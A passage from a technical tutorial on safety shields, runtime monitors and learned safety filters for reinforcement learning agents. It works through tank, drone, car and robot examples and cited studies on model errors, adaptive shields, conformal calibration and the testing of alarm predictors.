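Let $S$ be everything the real environment can do. If the model includes all of it, then $W(M) \subseteq W(S)$, and every state the shield treats as safe is safe. The shield also keeps the agent out of any states in $W(S)$ but not in $W(M)$, which is unnecessary but harmless. If the model lacks something the environment can do, $W(M)$ may contain dangerous states, and the shield may let the agent enter one.

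A designer who isn't sure whether the environment can do something should include it in the model. Including a behaviour that never occurs takes away some of the agent's freedom, but omitting one that does occur can void the guarantee, however accurate the rest of the model is.

Probabilities are harder to handle because neither overestimating nor underestimating them is always cautious. For the delivery drone, a higher chance of a gust makes cell 4A riskier, but it also makes the drone less likely to end up in 4A when it flies east from 3A.

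### Why the guarantee lapses without notice

In the game used to build a shield, the agent wins whenever a run departs from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove only that a run must leave the model before it can break the requirement. If the tank floods, the model was wrong, but the theorem still holds.

Once a run departs from the environment model, the game enters a "paradise state", which counts as winning and which it can never leave. The shield therefore allows every action from then on, and the basic construction raises no alarm when this happens.

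### A tank with the wrong inflow

Suppose the inlet of the hot-water tank can deliver 3 litres a second, although the model allows at most 2. The valve must keep each setting for three seconds, so opening it at level $\ell$ can raise the level to $\ell + 9$. With an upper limit of 99 litres, opening the valve is safe only up to 90. The shield allows opening up to 93, so it wrongly allows it at 91, 92 and 93.

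Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres while nobody is using water. After one second the level is 96. The model allows at most 95, so the model must be wrong. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, which raises the level to 99 and then to 102, above the tank's 100-litre capacity. The alarm comes too late to prevent the overflow unless the controller breaks the three-second rule and closes the valve early.

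The error is harder to spot when someone is running a bath. If 3 litres flow in and 1 litre flows out, the level rises by 2, which the model allows.

| Water use after the valve opens at 93 | Level after 1, 2 and 3 s | First reading that contradicts the model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96, 99, 102 | after 1 s |
| 1 litre in the first second | 95, 98, 101 | after 2 s |
| 1 litre in each of the first two seconds | 95, 97, 100 | after 3 s, together with the breach |

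A second limit is also wrong. If the valve is open and free to switch, the shield lets it stay open at 97 because the model predicts 99 at most, but the true level can reach 100 one second later. If the inlet has never run at full strength before, the breach is the first sign of the error.

Overestimating the inflow does much less harm than underestimating it. If the true inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve is safe as long as $\ell + 4.5 \le 99$, which in whole litres means up to 94. The shield therefore blocks one level needlessly.

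### Margins and ranges

The oldest defence against model errors is a safety margin. If a designer allows for an inflow of up to $q$ litres a second, the opening limit is $99 - 3q$. The table compares four choices of $q$ for two possible true values.

| Largest inflow in the model | Opening allowed up to | Wrongly allowed if the true maximum is 3 | Needlessly blocked if the true maximum is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
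| 1.5 | 94 | 91–94 | none |
| 2 | 93 | 91–93 | 94 |
| 3 | 90 | none | 91–94 |
| 4 | 87 | none | 88–94 |

In a 99-litre tank, a generous margin restricts the agent very little. But in the 7-litre tank, which has a shield only if the agent can open the valve at level 1, raising $q$ from 2 to 3 leaves no shield. The designer would then have to measure the inflow properly or change the valve.

For a probabilistic model, the counterpart of a margin is a range around each probability. The shield then uses the worst value in the range:

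$$r_h(s,a) = \max_{P \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, r_{h-1}(s'),$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that the designer considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the chance of a gust, which the drone's model puts at 5%, could be anything from 3% to 8%. The risk in 4A with one step left rises from 5% to 8%. Flying east from 3A with two steps left now has a risk of

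$$0.97 \cdot 8\% = 7.76\%,$$

compared with 4.75% before, so a shield with a limit of 5% blocks it. The calculation uses a weak wind for the first step and a strong one for the second. If the chance of a gust has to be the same in both cells, the worst case is $0.92 \cdot 8\% = 7.36\%$. Choosing the worst value separately at each step therefore adds surplus behaviour, which makes the shield slightly too strict but keeps it safe.

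Probability ranges protect against wrong values but not against missing outcomes. If the model doesn't include a gust that blows the drone south, putting ranges around the other probabilities won't add one.

### Keeping several models

A margin that covers every possibility makes the shield strict for the whole run, even after the agent has seen enough to rule most of them out. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of candidate models, each with a controller that they have proved safe for that model. If $M_t$ is the set of models still in play at step $t$, the agent may take an action only if every model in $M_t$ allows it. After each step, the algorithm removes the models that cannot explain what happened:

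$$M_{t+1} = \{\,m \in M_t \mid m \text{ allows the observed step}\,\}.$$

The restrictions loosen as the set of models shrinks. The agent can also experiment by choosing an action that is safe under every model but for which the models predict different results.

The candidate models come from templates that change a model, its controller and its safety proof together. One template adds an unknown disturbance to the equations of motion, and another turns a fixed obstacle into a moving one. A robot that can't tell whether the object ahead is a post or a pedestrian can keep a model for each.

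Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control, where a car has to keep its distance from the one in front. An unknown factor multiplied every acceleration command, changing at random between episodes but staying constant within each. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations. It had 204 fewer crashes and earned more reward than a method they had published the year before.

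The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and in this experiment one was. If none is, observation may eventually rule out every candidate. The basic algorithm allows an action if all the remaining models allow it, so it allows every action when no models remain. This is the paradise state again, and the agent loses all protection just when the evidence shows that none of the models fits. An engineer who implements the algorithm should treat an empty set of models as an alarm.

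The method also depends on candidates that make different predictions. If the tank's candidates are "inflow up to 2" and "inflow up to 3", a rise of 3 litres in a second rules out the narrow model, but any behaviour the narrow model allows also fits the wide one. So even if the narrow model is correct, the shield never relaxes the stricter limit of 90. The candidates "exactly 2" and "exactly 3" avoid this problem because one second with the valve open and no water use shows which is right, but they work only if the inflow is constant.

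### Tightening bounds from measurements

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list of candidates with bounds on unknown quantities. Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its speed, $e$ the stopping point and $b$ the deceleration that the brakes are guaranteed to achieve. The train is safe as long as

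$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le e.$$

The designer proves once, before the run, that the shield is safe for every value of $b$ that is a correct lower bound. During the run, the shield starts with a cautious value of $b$ and raises it as measurements come in. Raising $b$ can add states to the set that counts as safe but never removes any.

The same idea works for the car at the cliff. Suppose the designer knows only that the brakes manage at least 3 m/s², so the car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The car measures its deceleration under full braking, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 m/s². If $n$ independent readings average 5 m/s², then

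$$b = 5 - \frac{z_\varepsilon\, \sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

is a lower bound that is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75. A single reading gives a bound of 2.6, which is worse than the value the designer already had. Twenty-five readings give 4.5, and the stopping distance falls to 44 metres.

Each such bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. A separate policy, which the agent can learn, decides when to use the budget and how to weight the readings. Feng and colleagues hide the values of the readings from this policy, because it could otherwise take many measurements and keep only the most favourable ones, which would make the calculated error probability invalid. For a similar reason, the shield can't reuse a reading at a later step.

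The unknown can also vary from place to place. On a hilly line, gravity changes how well the train brakes, so the shield has to estimate the slope under the train. The designer supplies a limit $k$ on how much this effect can change per metre. A bound measured at one place loosens by $k$ for every metre the train moves away from that place.

The table compares the adaptive shield with the same shield when it cannot learn. Higher returns are better.

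| Task | Return without a shield | Return with a fixed shield | Return with an adaptive shield | Average crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly line | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on unfamiliar lines, irregular track | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on unfamiliar lines, smoother track and noisier sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
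| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield let the agent crash. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed one lost, and all of it in the bridge task, where a robot can cross safely only if it can learn where the bridge is. In the last task, the shield has to treat the other aircraft as hostile until the agent has evidence that the aircraft follows the collision-avoidance rules. The shield added at most 15% to the training time.

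Someone has to write the model and prove it safe, but much of this work is automatic. Of the 32 statements that needed proof across the case studies, 27 required little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove the other five in under an hour each.

The guarantee still applies only to what Feng and colleagues call a "compatible" environment, one that moves as the equations allow and whose measurement errors follow the stated distribution. The designer no longer needs to know the slope of the track, but does need to know how fast the slope can change. The car's bound of 4.5 m/s² likewise assumes that all 25 readings came from the same kind of road. If the car then drives onto ice, the bound is wrong, and more readings from the dry road would have made the error larger.

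### Checking that the model still fits

Margins and bounds fail without warning when the real environment falls outside them, so a system also needs to check that the environment is still behaving as the model allows. A monitor's out-of-model verdict is one such check. A shield can include one with little extra work because it already follows the run in its model automaton. The engineer only has to raise an alarm when the automaton enters its error state.

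*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from safety proofs for machines that combine software with continuous motion. The proved properties hold if the real system fits the model, but otherwise they may not. The method takes a verified model and produces a formula that a program can evaluate at each step, along with a proof that the model allows any step satisfying the formula. The formula checks that the verified controller could have taken the same action and that the resulting change in the sensor readings is consistent with the model.

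For the hot-water tank, the second check is simple. While the valve is open, the level must rise by 0 to 2 litres each second, since at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 flows out. While the valve is closed, the level must fall by 0 to 1 litre each second. Checks for trains and aircraft are much more complicated, and an engineer writing them by hand could easily leave out a condition the proof depends on.

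In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extend the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, and verified monitors check this while the program runs. The team tested the approach on ordinary robot hardware.

Inaccurate sensors can make the check miss errors in the model. If the tank's level reading can be off by half a litre either way, a true rise of 2 litres can look like 3. Only an apparent rise of more than 3 litres proves that the model is wrong, so a true rise of 3 may raise no alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems like this, whose state can be only partly observed.

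Passing the check doesn't show that the model is right. The tank may fit its model for years because the water pressure has never been high enough to deliver 3 litres a second. ModelPlex's claim therefore covers only the run it monitors.

### What to do when the check fails

An alarm is useful only if some action can still prevent the harm. Mitsch and Platzer's system responds with a fail-safe action from the verified model. Their proof that this action works requires a limit on how far the real system departs from the model, and without that limit the action is only a best effort.

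Such a limit can be worth having even if it is loose. Suppose the designer of the tank expects at most 2 litres a second, is certain that the pipe cannot deliver more than 3, and lets the controller close the valve early after an alarm. The worst case is now an error that stays hidden for as long as possible: two seconds with a rise of 2 litres each, which raise no alarm, and then one with a rise of 3. Opening the valve is safe if

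$$\ell + 2 + 2 + 3 \le 99, \quad\text{so}\quad \ell \le 92.$$

Without the check, the limit would have to be 90, so the check recovers two of the three litres lost to the margin, though it causes some wear on the valve when the alarm goes off. If the valve cannot close early, the check recovers nothing, because the controller cannot act on the alarm.

The car on a wet road is in the same position. The shield brakes at 42 metres, and the first reading shows the car slowing at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. The natural fallback is to brake as hard as possible, but the car is already doing that. A fallback has to do something the ordinary shield has not already tried, such as applying an emergency brake or breaking a rule the designer is prepared to see broken.

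*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses learning as the fallback. When events no longer match the model, the agent stops trying to be efficient and tries to learn its way back to states that the model covers. The safety proof does not apply again until it reaches them. In the cruise-control test, this method had 204 more crashes over the 1,000 episodes than its successor, which prepares several models in advance.

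### Repairing the model during the run

A system that returns to its old model after an alarm will make the same mistake again. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues change the model and, if necessary, the requirement while the agent is at work. They write both in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic made up of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent has to meet. The restriction keeps the computation of a shield polynomial in the number of game states. When the environment breaks an assumption, the program pauses the agent and does the following:

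1. Weaken the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. Check whether the agent can still meet all its guarantees. If so, compute a new shield.
3. If not, find a way in which the environment could force a breach, and use it to choose a guarantee to weaken. Repeat until a shield exists.

One test uses a pump that drains a mine. The pump must run whenever the water was high at the previous step, and must be off whenever there was methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. This holds during training but not in deployment, and when both occur, the two rules contradict each other. The repair drops the assumption and limits the first rule to high water without methane.

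The table shows how often agents kept to the rules, and their average reward in deployment. Costs make all the rewards negative.

| Agent | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with an adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built for the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
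| Two methods that learn under a safety constraint | 100% | 1% | −780 and −691 |

The fixed shield fails in deployment because, when high water and methane coincide, it has no allowed action and then lets through whatever the agent chooses. The adaptive shield reduces reward very little by comparison.

Georgescu and colleagues measure these success rates against the repaired rules, under which high water no longer counts as a failure while there is methane. An episode of methane lasts four steps on average. In that time the strongest inflow can add 8 units of water, enough to raise the level from the high-water mark of 10 to the simulation's maximum of 18. The adaptive shield can therefore score 100% while the mine fills with water. Leaving the pump off may well be the right choice, but it doesn't follow from logic alone, because weakening the methane rule would also have removed the contradiction.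 The researchers weakened the high-water rule instead because they judged an explosion to be worse.

They also tried requiring that high water always clears eventually. No shield can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, so they had to assume that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. No finite run can refute that assumption, so the checker can only warn that such a methane-free period is long overdue.

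The second test is the submarine game *Seaquest*. In the model, each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but in the altered game the rate doubles once the supply falls to 48. A fixed shield built for the old rate almost never kept the submarine from running out of oxygen. The adaptive shield always prevented this, as did a shield built in advance for the new rate. The adaptive shield's repair made this possible by removing the goal of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels.

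The timing of the fault helped. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92, which takes 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. The fault appears with 48 left. If it had appeared at 44, a submarine at the bottom would already have had too little oxygen to surface when the repair began, although the old shield would have classified it as safe.

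The repaired assumptions fit everything that has happened so far, but the environment may break them again at the next step. Repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that it could become a bottleneck for large specifications. The delay matters more on a submarine, which keeps using oxygen during the repair, than in a game, which can wait for a new shield.

### Errors that no model of the environment reveals

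All these checks compare readings with a model of how things change, so they miss any error that leaves the readings plausible. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 50. A constant level is possible with the valve open, if 1 litre flows in and 1 flows out, or with the valve closed, if nobody is using water. The readings therefore always fit the model, and a better model of the water would not change that. The shield never restricts the agent, and the tank overflows or runs dry. A second sensor would expose the fault.

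Cameras and neural networks can fail in the same way. A shield works with facts such as "there is an obstacle in cell 5A", which a vision system has to derive from images. If a drone's vision system consistently mistakes a glass wall for open air, every step up to the collision is consistent with the environment model.

A designer can also leave a feature of the world out of the model. Omitting irrelevant details makes shields computable, but someone has to judge which details are irrelevant. If a new power line crosses a cell that the drone's map shows as free, nothing contradicts the model until the drone hits the line. Some omissions show up earlier. If the designer forgot that cold weather drains the battery faster, a check can detect that the charge is falling by more than the model allows.

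No check can find a harm that the requirement leaves out. The tank's requirement is that the level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. If the heater uses the least energy when the tank is nearly empty, an agent rewarded for saving energy will learn to keep it nearly empty. The household then has too little water for a bath, even though the model is correct and the shield works perfectly.

### Why an imperfect shield can still be worth having

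Even the shield with the wrong inflow prevents most overflows. It wrongly allows the agent to open the valve at three levels and to leave it open at one more. But it still blocks opening at levels of 94 and above, where an untrained agent without a shield would be just as likely to flood the room as at the wrongly allowed levels.

An agent that learns to be safe in a simulator, without an explicit environment model, still depends on the simulator being accurate, and that dependence is harder to see. In the mine, both methods that learned under a safety constraint followed the rules throughout training but almost never in deployment. In *Seaquest*, they never ran out of oxygen, but only because they had learned to be so cautious that they scored about 20 points, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield. With a shield, an engineer can read the assumptions, test them one by one and find out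 afterwards which failed.

The strongest reason for caution is that agents can come to rely on their shields. An agent that has always had one may never learn to avoid danger, as the agents trained on *Snake* showed when they had to play without theirs. If a fuller tank earns more reward, the agent will also learn to open the valve at exactly 93, the highest level the shield allows. A small error in that limit then matters every day, though it would never have affected an unshielded agent that had learned to stop at 80.

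## Learning the environment model from data

In the earlier examples, engineers could write down how the tank fills or how the train brakes, even if they didn't know a few constants. Nobody can write such a model for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, because whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag folds and how they slide. But engineers have recordings of such systems, including some runs that ended in a violation. They can infer a model from these recordings or train a program to predict the monitor's verdict directly.

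### Growing an automaton from recorded runs

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build the shield while the agent learns. Their program records every run, infers a finite automaton from the records and computes a shield from the automaton in the usual way. It repeats this as more runs come in.

The program first arranges the runs in a tree, where two runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges nodes that appear to be the same situation reached by different routes. In one test, an agent walks on a grid beside a cliff and learns only whether its last move was safe, ended in a fall or reached the goal. Suppose going north, east and south from the start ended in a fall. Going north twice and then south leads to the same cell as going north once. If the program has merged those two nodes, the shield also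 blocks the last move of "north, north, south, east, south", even though the agent has never tried that sequence.

The standard merging algorithm treats two nodes as the same unless the records show a difference. Early in training there are few records, so the algorithm merges situations that have little in common, and the shield blocks safe moves. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if the records contain a long enough sequence of steps that followed both.

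The automaton has a gap wherever the agent has not yet tried an action. The usual construction would block untried actions, so the agent could never explore. The new shield treats them as safe and blocks an action only if the automaton contains a response to it that leads to danger. This makes the model optimistic rather than conservative, so safety is certain only once the automaton covers everything the real system can do.

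Violations therefore continued during training. On a grid shared with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of training episodes with a violation fell by a fifth, from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car-racing game, where a violation meant spinning off the road, that number fell by about 77%. The designers had helped the car-racing shield by adding a rule against leaving the road for several steps in a row, which is harmless in itself but often comes before a spin.

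Wrong merges can also hurt the finished agent. On the shared grid, the best agents trained with the shield were safe in 73% of test runs, compared with 80% for those trained without one. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield blocked useful exploration. Their method also assumes that the same pair of moves by agent and environment always has the same effect. In addition, someone has to reduce each camera image to a few facts, such as "the road curves left".

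### Sampling futures in a neural model

A *world model* removes the need to choose those facts by hand. It is a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list changes after each action. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one as the environment model for Atari games. Someone still has to label which states are unsafe. When the agent proposes an action, the shield does the following:

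1. Simulate 512 futures of 15 steps each in the world model, starting with the proposed action and then following the agent's own policy.
2. Estimate the cost of violations in the 15 steps after that with a separate network.
3. Carry out the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe. Otherwise, use a backup policy that has learned only to avoid violations.

The permitted risk is 10%. The shield demands 99% because it reserves nine percentage points for errors in its estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, except with probability $\delta$, if the number of futures $m$ satisfies

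$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

and the model's error at each step is at most $\varepsilon/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps. The error here is the largest difference between the true and the predicted probability of any event.

With $\varepsilon = 0.09$, 512 futures give $\delta \approx 25\%$, so a single estimate could be too far off one time in four. About 1,300 futures would reduce this to 1%. The condition on the model is much harder to meet. Over 30 steps, the model's error must not exceed 0.3 percentage points per step in any state that matters for safety. Nobody knows how to check this for a neural model of images.

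The table shows the number of violations in one training run of 10 million steps per game. Both agents learned with the same kind of world model.

| Game | What counts as a violation | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | being hit, or overheating the gun | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| *Double Dunk* | going out of bounds, or shooting too early | 877,499 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 |
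| *Kung-Fu Master* | losing a life or energy | 427,476 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | being hit, running out of oxygen, or surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 40,147 |

The reduction ranged from 21% to 97%, and the best scores were about the same or higher with the shield. In *Enduro*, however, two older learning methods without a shield had fewer crashes than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the shield offers few guarantees early in training, when the model, backup policy and cost estimates are still poor.

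### Safety filters in a learned state space

Because this shield simulates the agent's own policy, it may block an action that would be safe if a better policy took over afterwards. A *latent safety filter* instead looks for the best possible recovery. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the filter's two parts as a value function that measures how close the robot is to inevitable failure and a policy that steers the robot away from it.

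Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for the bag of sweets. They first train a classifier $\ell$ that is negative when a failure is visible, for example when there are sweets on the table. For a world model without randomness, the value of a latent state $z$ is then

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\big\},$$

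where $z'_a$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. A negative value means that every course of action ends in a visible failure. The equation resembles the backward computation of dangerous states, but it uses the model's prediction where the game used the worst reply. It therefore finds only failures that are inevitable within the model. The filter lets the robot act freely while the predicted value stays above a small margin.

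The latent state has hundreds of dimensions or more, too many to solve the equation exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate the solution by reinforcement learning inside the world model. For the sweets experiment, they recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 in which they deliberately spilled some. They tested the filter on a robot that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. Over 15 lifts, the filter reduced the number of lifts with a spill by 64%, and in all but one of the remaining spills the robot lost less than 5% of the contents.

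The classifier defines what counts as a failure before the filter is trained. *AnySafe* instead lets the user define failure at run time with an image of the situation to avoid.

### Setting the alarm threshold from past failures

*Conformal prediction* gives a statistical guarantee without requiring the model to be right. It takes any program that gives each proposed action a danger score, and uses recorded failures to decide how high a score is acceptable. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it as follows, where $\delta$ is the share of dangerous actions that the filter may miss:

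1. Collect $n$ dangerous actions that played no part in training the scoring program, and compute their scores.
2. Let $k$ be $\delta(n+1)$, rounded down, and let the threshold $\tau$ be the $k$-th smallest score.
3. From then on, refuse every action whose score is $\tau$ or higher.

For a new dangerous action with score $s$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(s < \tau) \le \delta.$$

The new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and the filter misses the action only if the score is among the lowest $k$. Mootz and colleagues had 598 dangerous actions and chose $\delta = 2\%$, so $k$ was 11 and the chance of a miss was at most 11 in 599. The guarantee holds even for a useless scoring program, but the filter then has to refuse nearly every safe action as well.

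The argument assumes that the new action and the calibration actions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are all independent draws from the same source. Successive steps of one run are too similar to count as independent draws, so Mootz and colleagues took only one action from each recorded run.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all dangerous actions. In the test, a planner steers a ball through a maze to a goal, and a filter brakes the ball if an action looks dangerous. The maze contains a block whose position only the camera reveals. One filter, which used the planner's latent state, missed 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, within the guaranteed rate, but 15% of those in which the block was the danger. The planner's network had learned to predict the ball's movement and had dropped the block from its latent state, so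 the filter could not react to the block. The overall miss rate stayed low because the filter caught nearly all the dangers from the walls.

A second filter had its own network, trained only to recognise danger. It missed 2.9% of the dangers from the block and refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the first filter. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals with the second filter, the same share as without a filter, but only 39% with the first. An engineer should therefore check the miss rate for each kind of danger separately.

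Conformal prediction can also calibrate a verdict on a temporal-logic formula. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses robustness, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies a requirement. For the car at the cliff, robustness could be the smallest distance to the edge during the run. The calibration score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. Suppose calibration shows that the prediction exceeds the true distance by more than 4 metres in at most 5% of runs. If the program predicts the car will stop 6 metres from the edge, the true distance is at least 2 metres with at least 95% probability, and the monitor can report that the requirement will hold. A prediction of 3 metres would leave the verdict open. The method also allows for new runs from a different distribution than the calibration runs,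 such as runs on a wetter road.

### A verdict on an unknown Markov chain

Some monitors can learn from only the run they are watching. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) considers a system that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities (a Markov chain). The monitor observes the current state and needs no model of the chain, only a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of any transition that can occur.

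The monitor builds the chain that makes the observed run most likely. This chain contains only the states and transitions seen so far, with probabilities proportional to how often each transition occurred. Fischer proves that in this chain the run will satisfy the requirement with probability 0 or 1, so the monitor can always return true or false instead of "inconclusive", even for liveness requirements.

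The confidence level is based on a ratio. It divides the likelihood of the run under the monitor's chain by the highest likelihood under any chain that would give the opposite verdict. Take a pump that should work again and again for ever, and suppose that it has been stuck for $k$ steps. In the monitor's chain it stays stuck, so the verdict is false. In any chain with the opposite verdict, the pump must have some way out, which it has failed to take $k$ times. The ratio is therefore

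$$\frac{1}{(1-p_{\min})^k}.$$

With $p_{\min} = 1\%$, the confidence is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. It is a ratio, which Fischer compares to betting odds. It is not the probability that the verdict is correct, which would depend on the prior probability of each possible chain. Early verdicts can be wrong, but with probability 1 the verdict eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without limit.

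This monitor is of little use when a breach comes suddenly, because its chain contains only states that the run has already visited. If those states are all safe, the chain gives no warning of a breach.

### Learning about danger without entering it

An agent with an automaton-based shield may have to fall off the cliff before the shield can block the move. Calibration also depends on dangerous actions that have already occurred, because the miss rate $\delta$ can be no smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of dangerous actions recorded. A miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 of them, and a miss rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

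The proofs for learned models show how much experience a guarantee can require. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli estimate unknown transition probabilities by counting. Their guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 |S|\,\ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions. That includes the actions the shield is supposed to prevent. A similar bound in their 2023 paper gives a sense of scale. For a small grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, the horizon and error margin from the Atari tests, and 95% confidence, it requires more than 11 million tries of each action in each cell.

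A neural model trained on too few examples of danger can predict that a dangerous action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a certain forbidden area. When they simulated driving into it, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere, because the model tends to produce states like those in its training data, which were all outside the area. A filter based on this model would treat driving into the area as an escape route.

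Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. Conformal prediction uses ordinary recordings to set the level of disagreement above which a situation counts as unfamiliar. This guarantees that the filter rarely mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not that it recognises unfamiliar situations. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the earlier one.

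Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in a simulated car's path, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed below its limit until the car crashed. In a second simulation, where a robot arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, the original latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save.

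Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next image to measure its error. They use recent errors to choose a radius and take the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the new prediction. The radius grows after an error that exceeds it and otherwise tends to shrink. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed camera images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best rival filter.

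The basic form of this adjustment keeps the long-run share of errors outside the radius close to a chosen level, even if new runs do not resemble old ones. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the share is within $17/T$ of 20% after $T$ steps. But this limits prediction errors, not crashes, and a long-run average does not rule out a single fall, which is enough to end a car's run. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, and the guarantee for the capped version again assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. They point out that the filter itself can break this assumption, because it makes the robot perform recovery movements that the calibration runs may not contain.

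In practice, engineers can cause failures deliberately where doing so does little harm, such as spilling sweets on a table 150 times. For a car, they can use a simulator or learn from a harmless event that usually precedes the failure, as Waga and colleagues did with leaving the road.

### Testing a predictor

A test has to count missed violations and false alarms separately, because a predictor can avoid misses by always raising the alarm, or avoid false alarms by never raising it. The test also has to measure how early the alarm comes, and should measure this relative to the last moment at which action still helps. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a robot knocks over two blocks. The fall is complete at step 28, but their filter marks it as inevitable from step 14. If that is right, an alarm at step 20 comes eight steps before the visible failure but six steps too late to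 prevent it.

The last moment when a failure could still be avoided is difficult to find because recordings show only when the failure happened. For a simple simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the dangerous states exactly. Mootz and colleagues simulated each recorded action followed by full braking, and labelled the action dangerous if the ball still hit something. Such labels depend on which rescue manoeuvre is simulated.

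Even a predictor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs are bound to end in a violation, a predictor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other runs | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 9 of about 59 alarms are correct, or 15%. The arithmetic is the same for an automaton, a world model or a language model. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave about five false alarms and make 64% of the alarms correct, whereas catching the tenth doomed run instead would hardly change the 15% figure.

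Test results can hide this problem if danger is more common in the test than in normal use. In Nakamura and colleagues' car simulation, the filter missed 1.4% of dangerous states and wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe ones. About 22% of all states were dangerous, so 91% of its alarms were correct. If the same error rates applied to runs, and only 1% of runs were doomed, 27% of the alarms would be correct.

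False alarms also add up within a run. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 0.1% of independent checks raises at least one in 16% of flights with 180 checks, so testers should count false alarms per run. Tests should also let the filter take control, because its interventions affect what happens next. In Cao and Bansal's tests, the disagreement-based filter did well on many replayed recordings but often brought the robot to a standstill in a simulation where it could intervene.

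Rare violations also make the miss rate hard to measure. If a predictor catches 9 of 10 doomed runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate extends from about 55% to almost 100%. Measuring a catch rate of 90% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 doomed runs, or almost 40,000 runs in total if one in a hundred is doomed.

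## Predictive checks on agents built from language models

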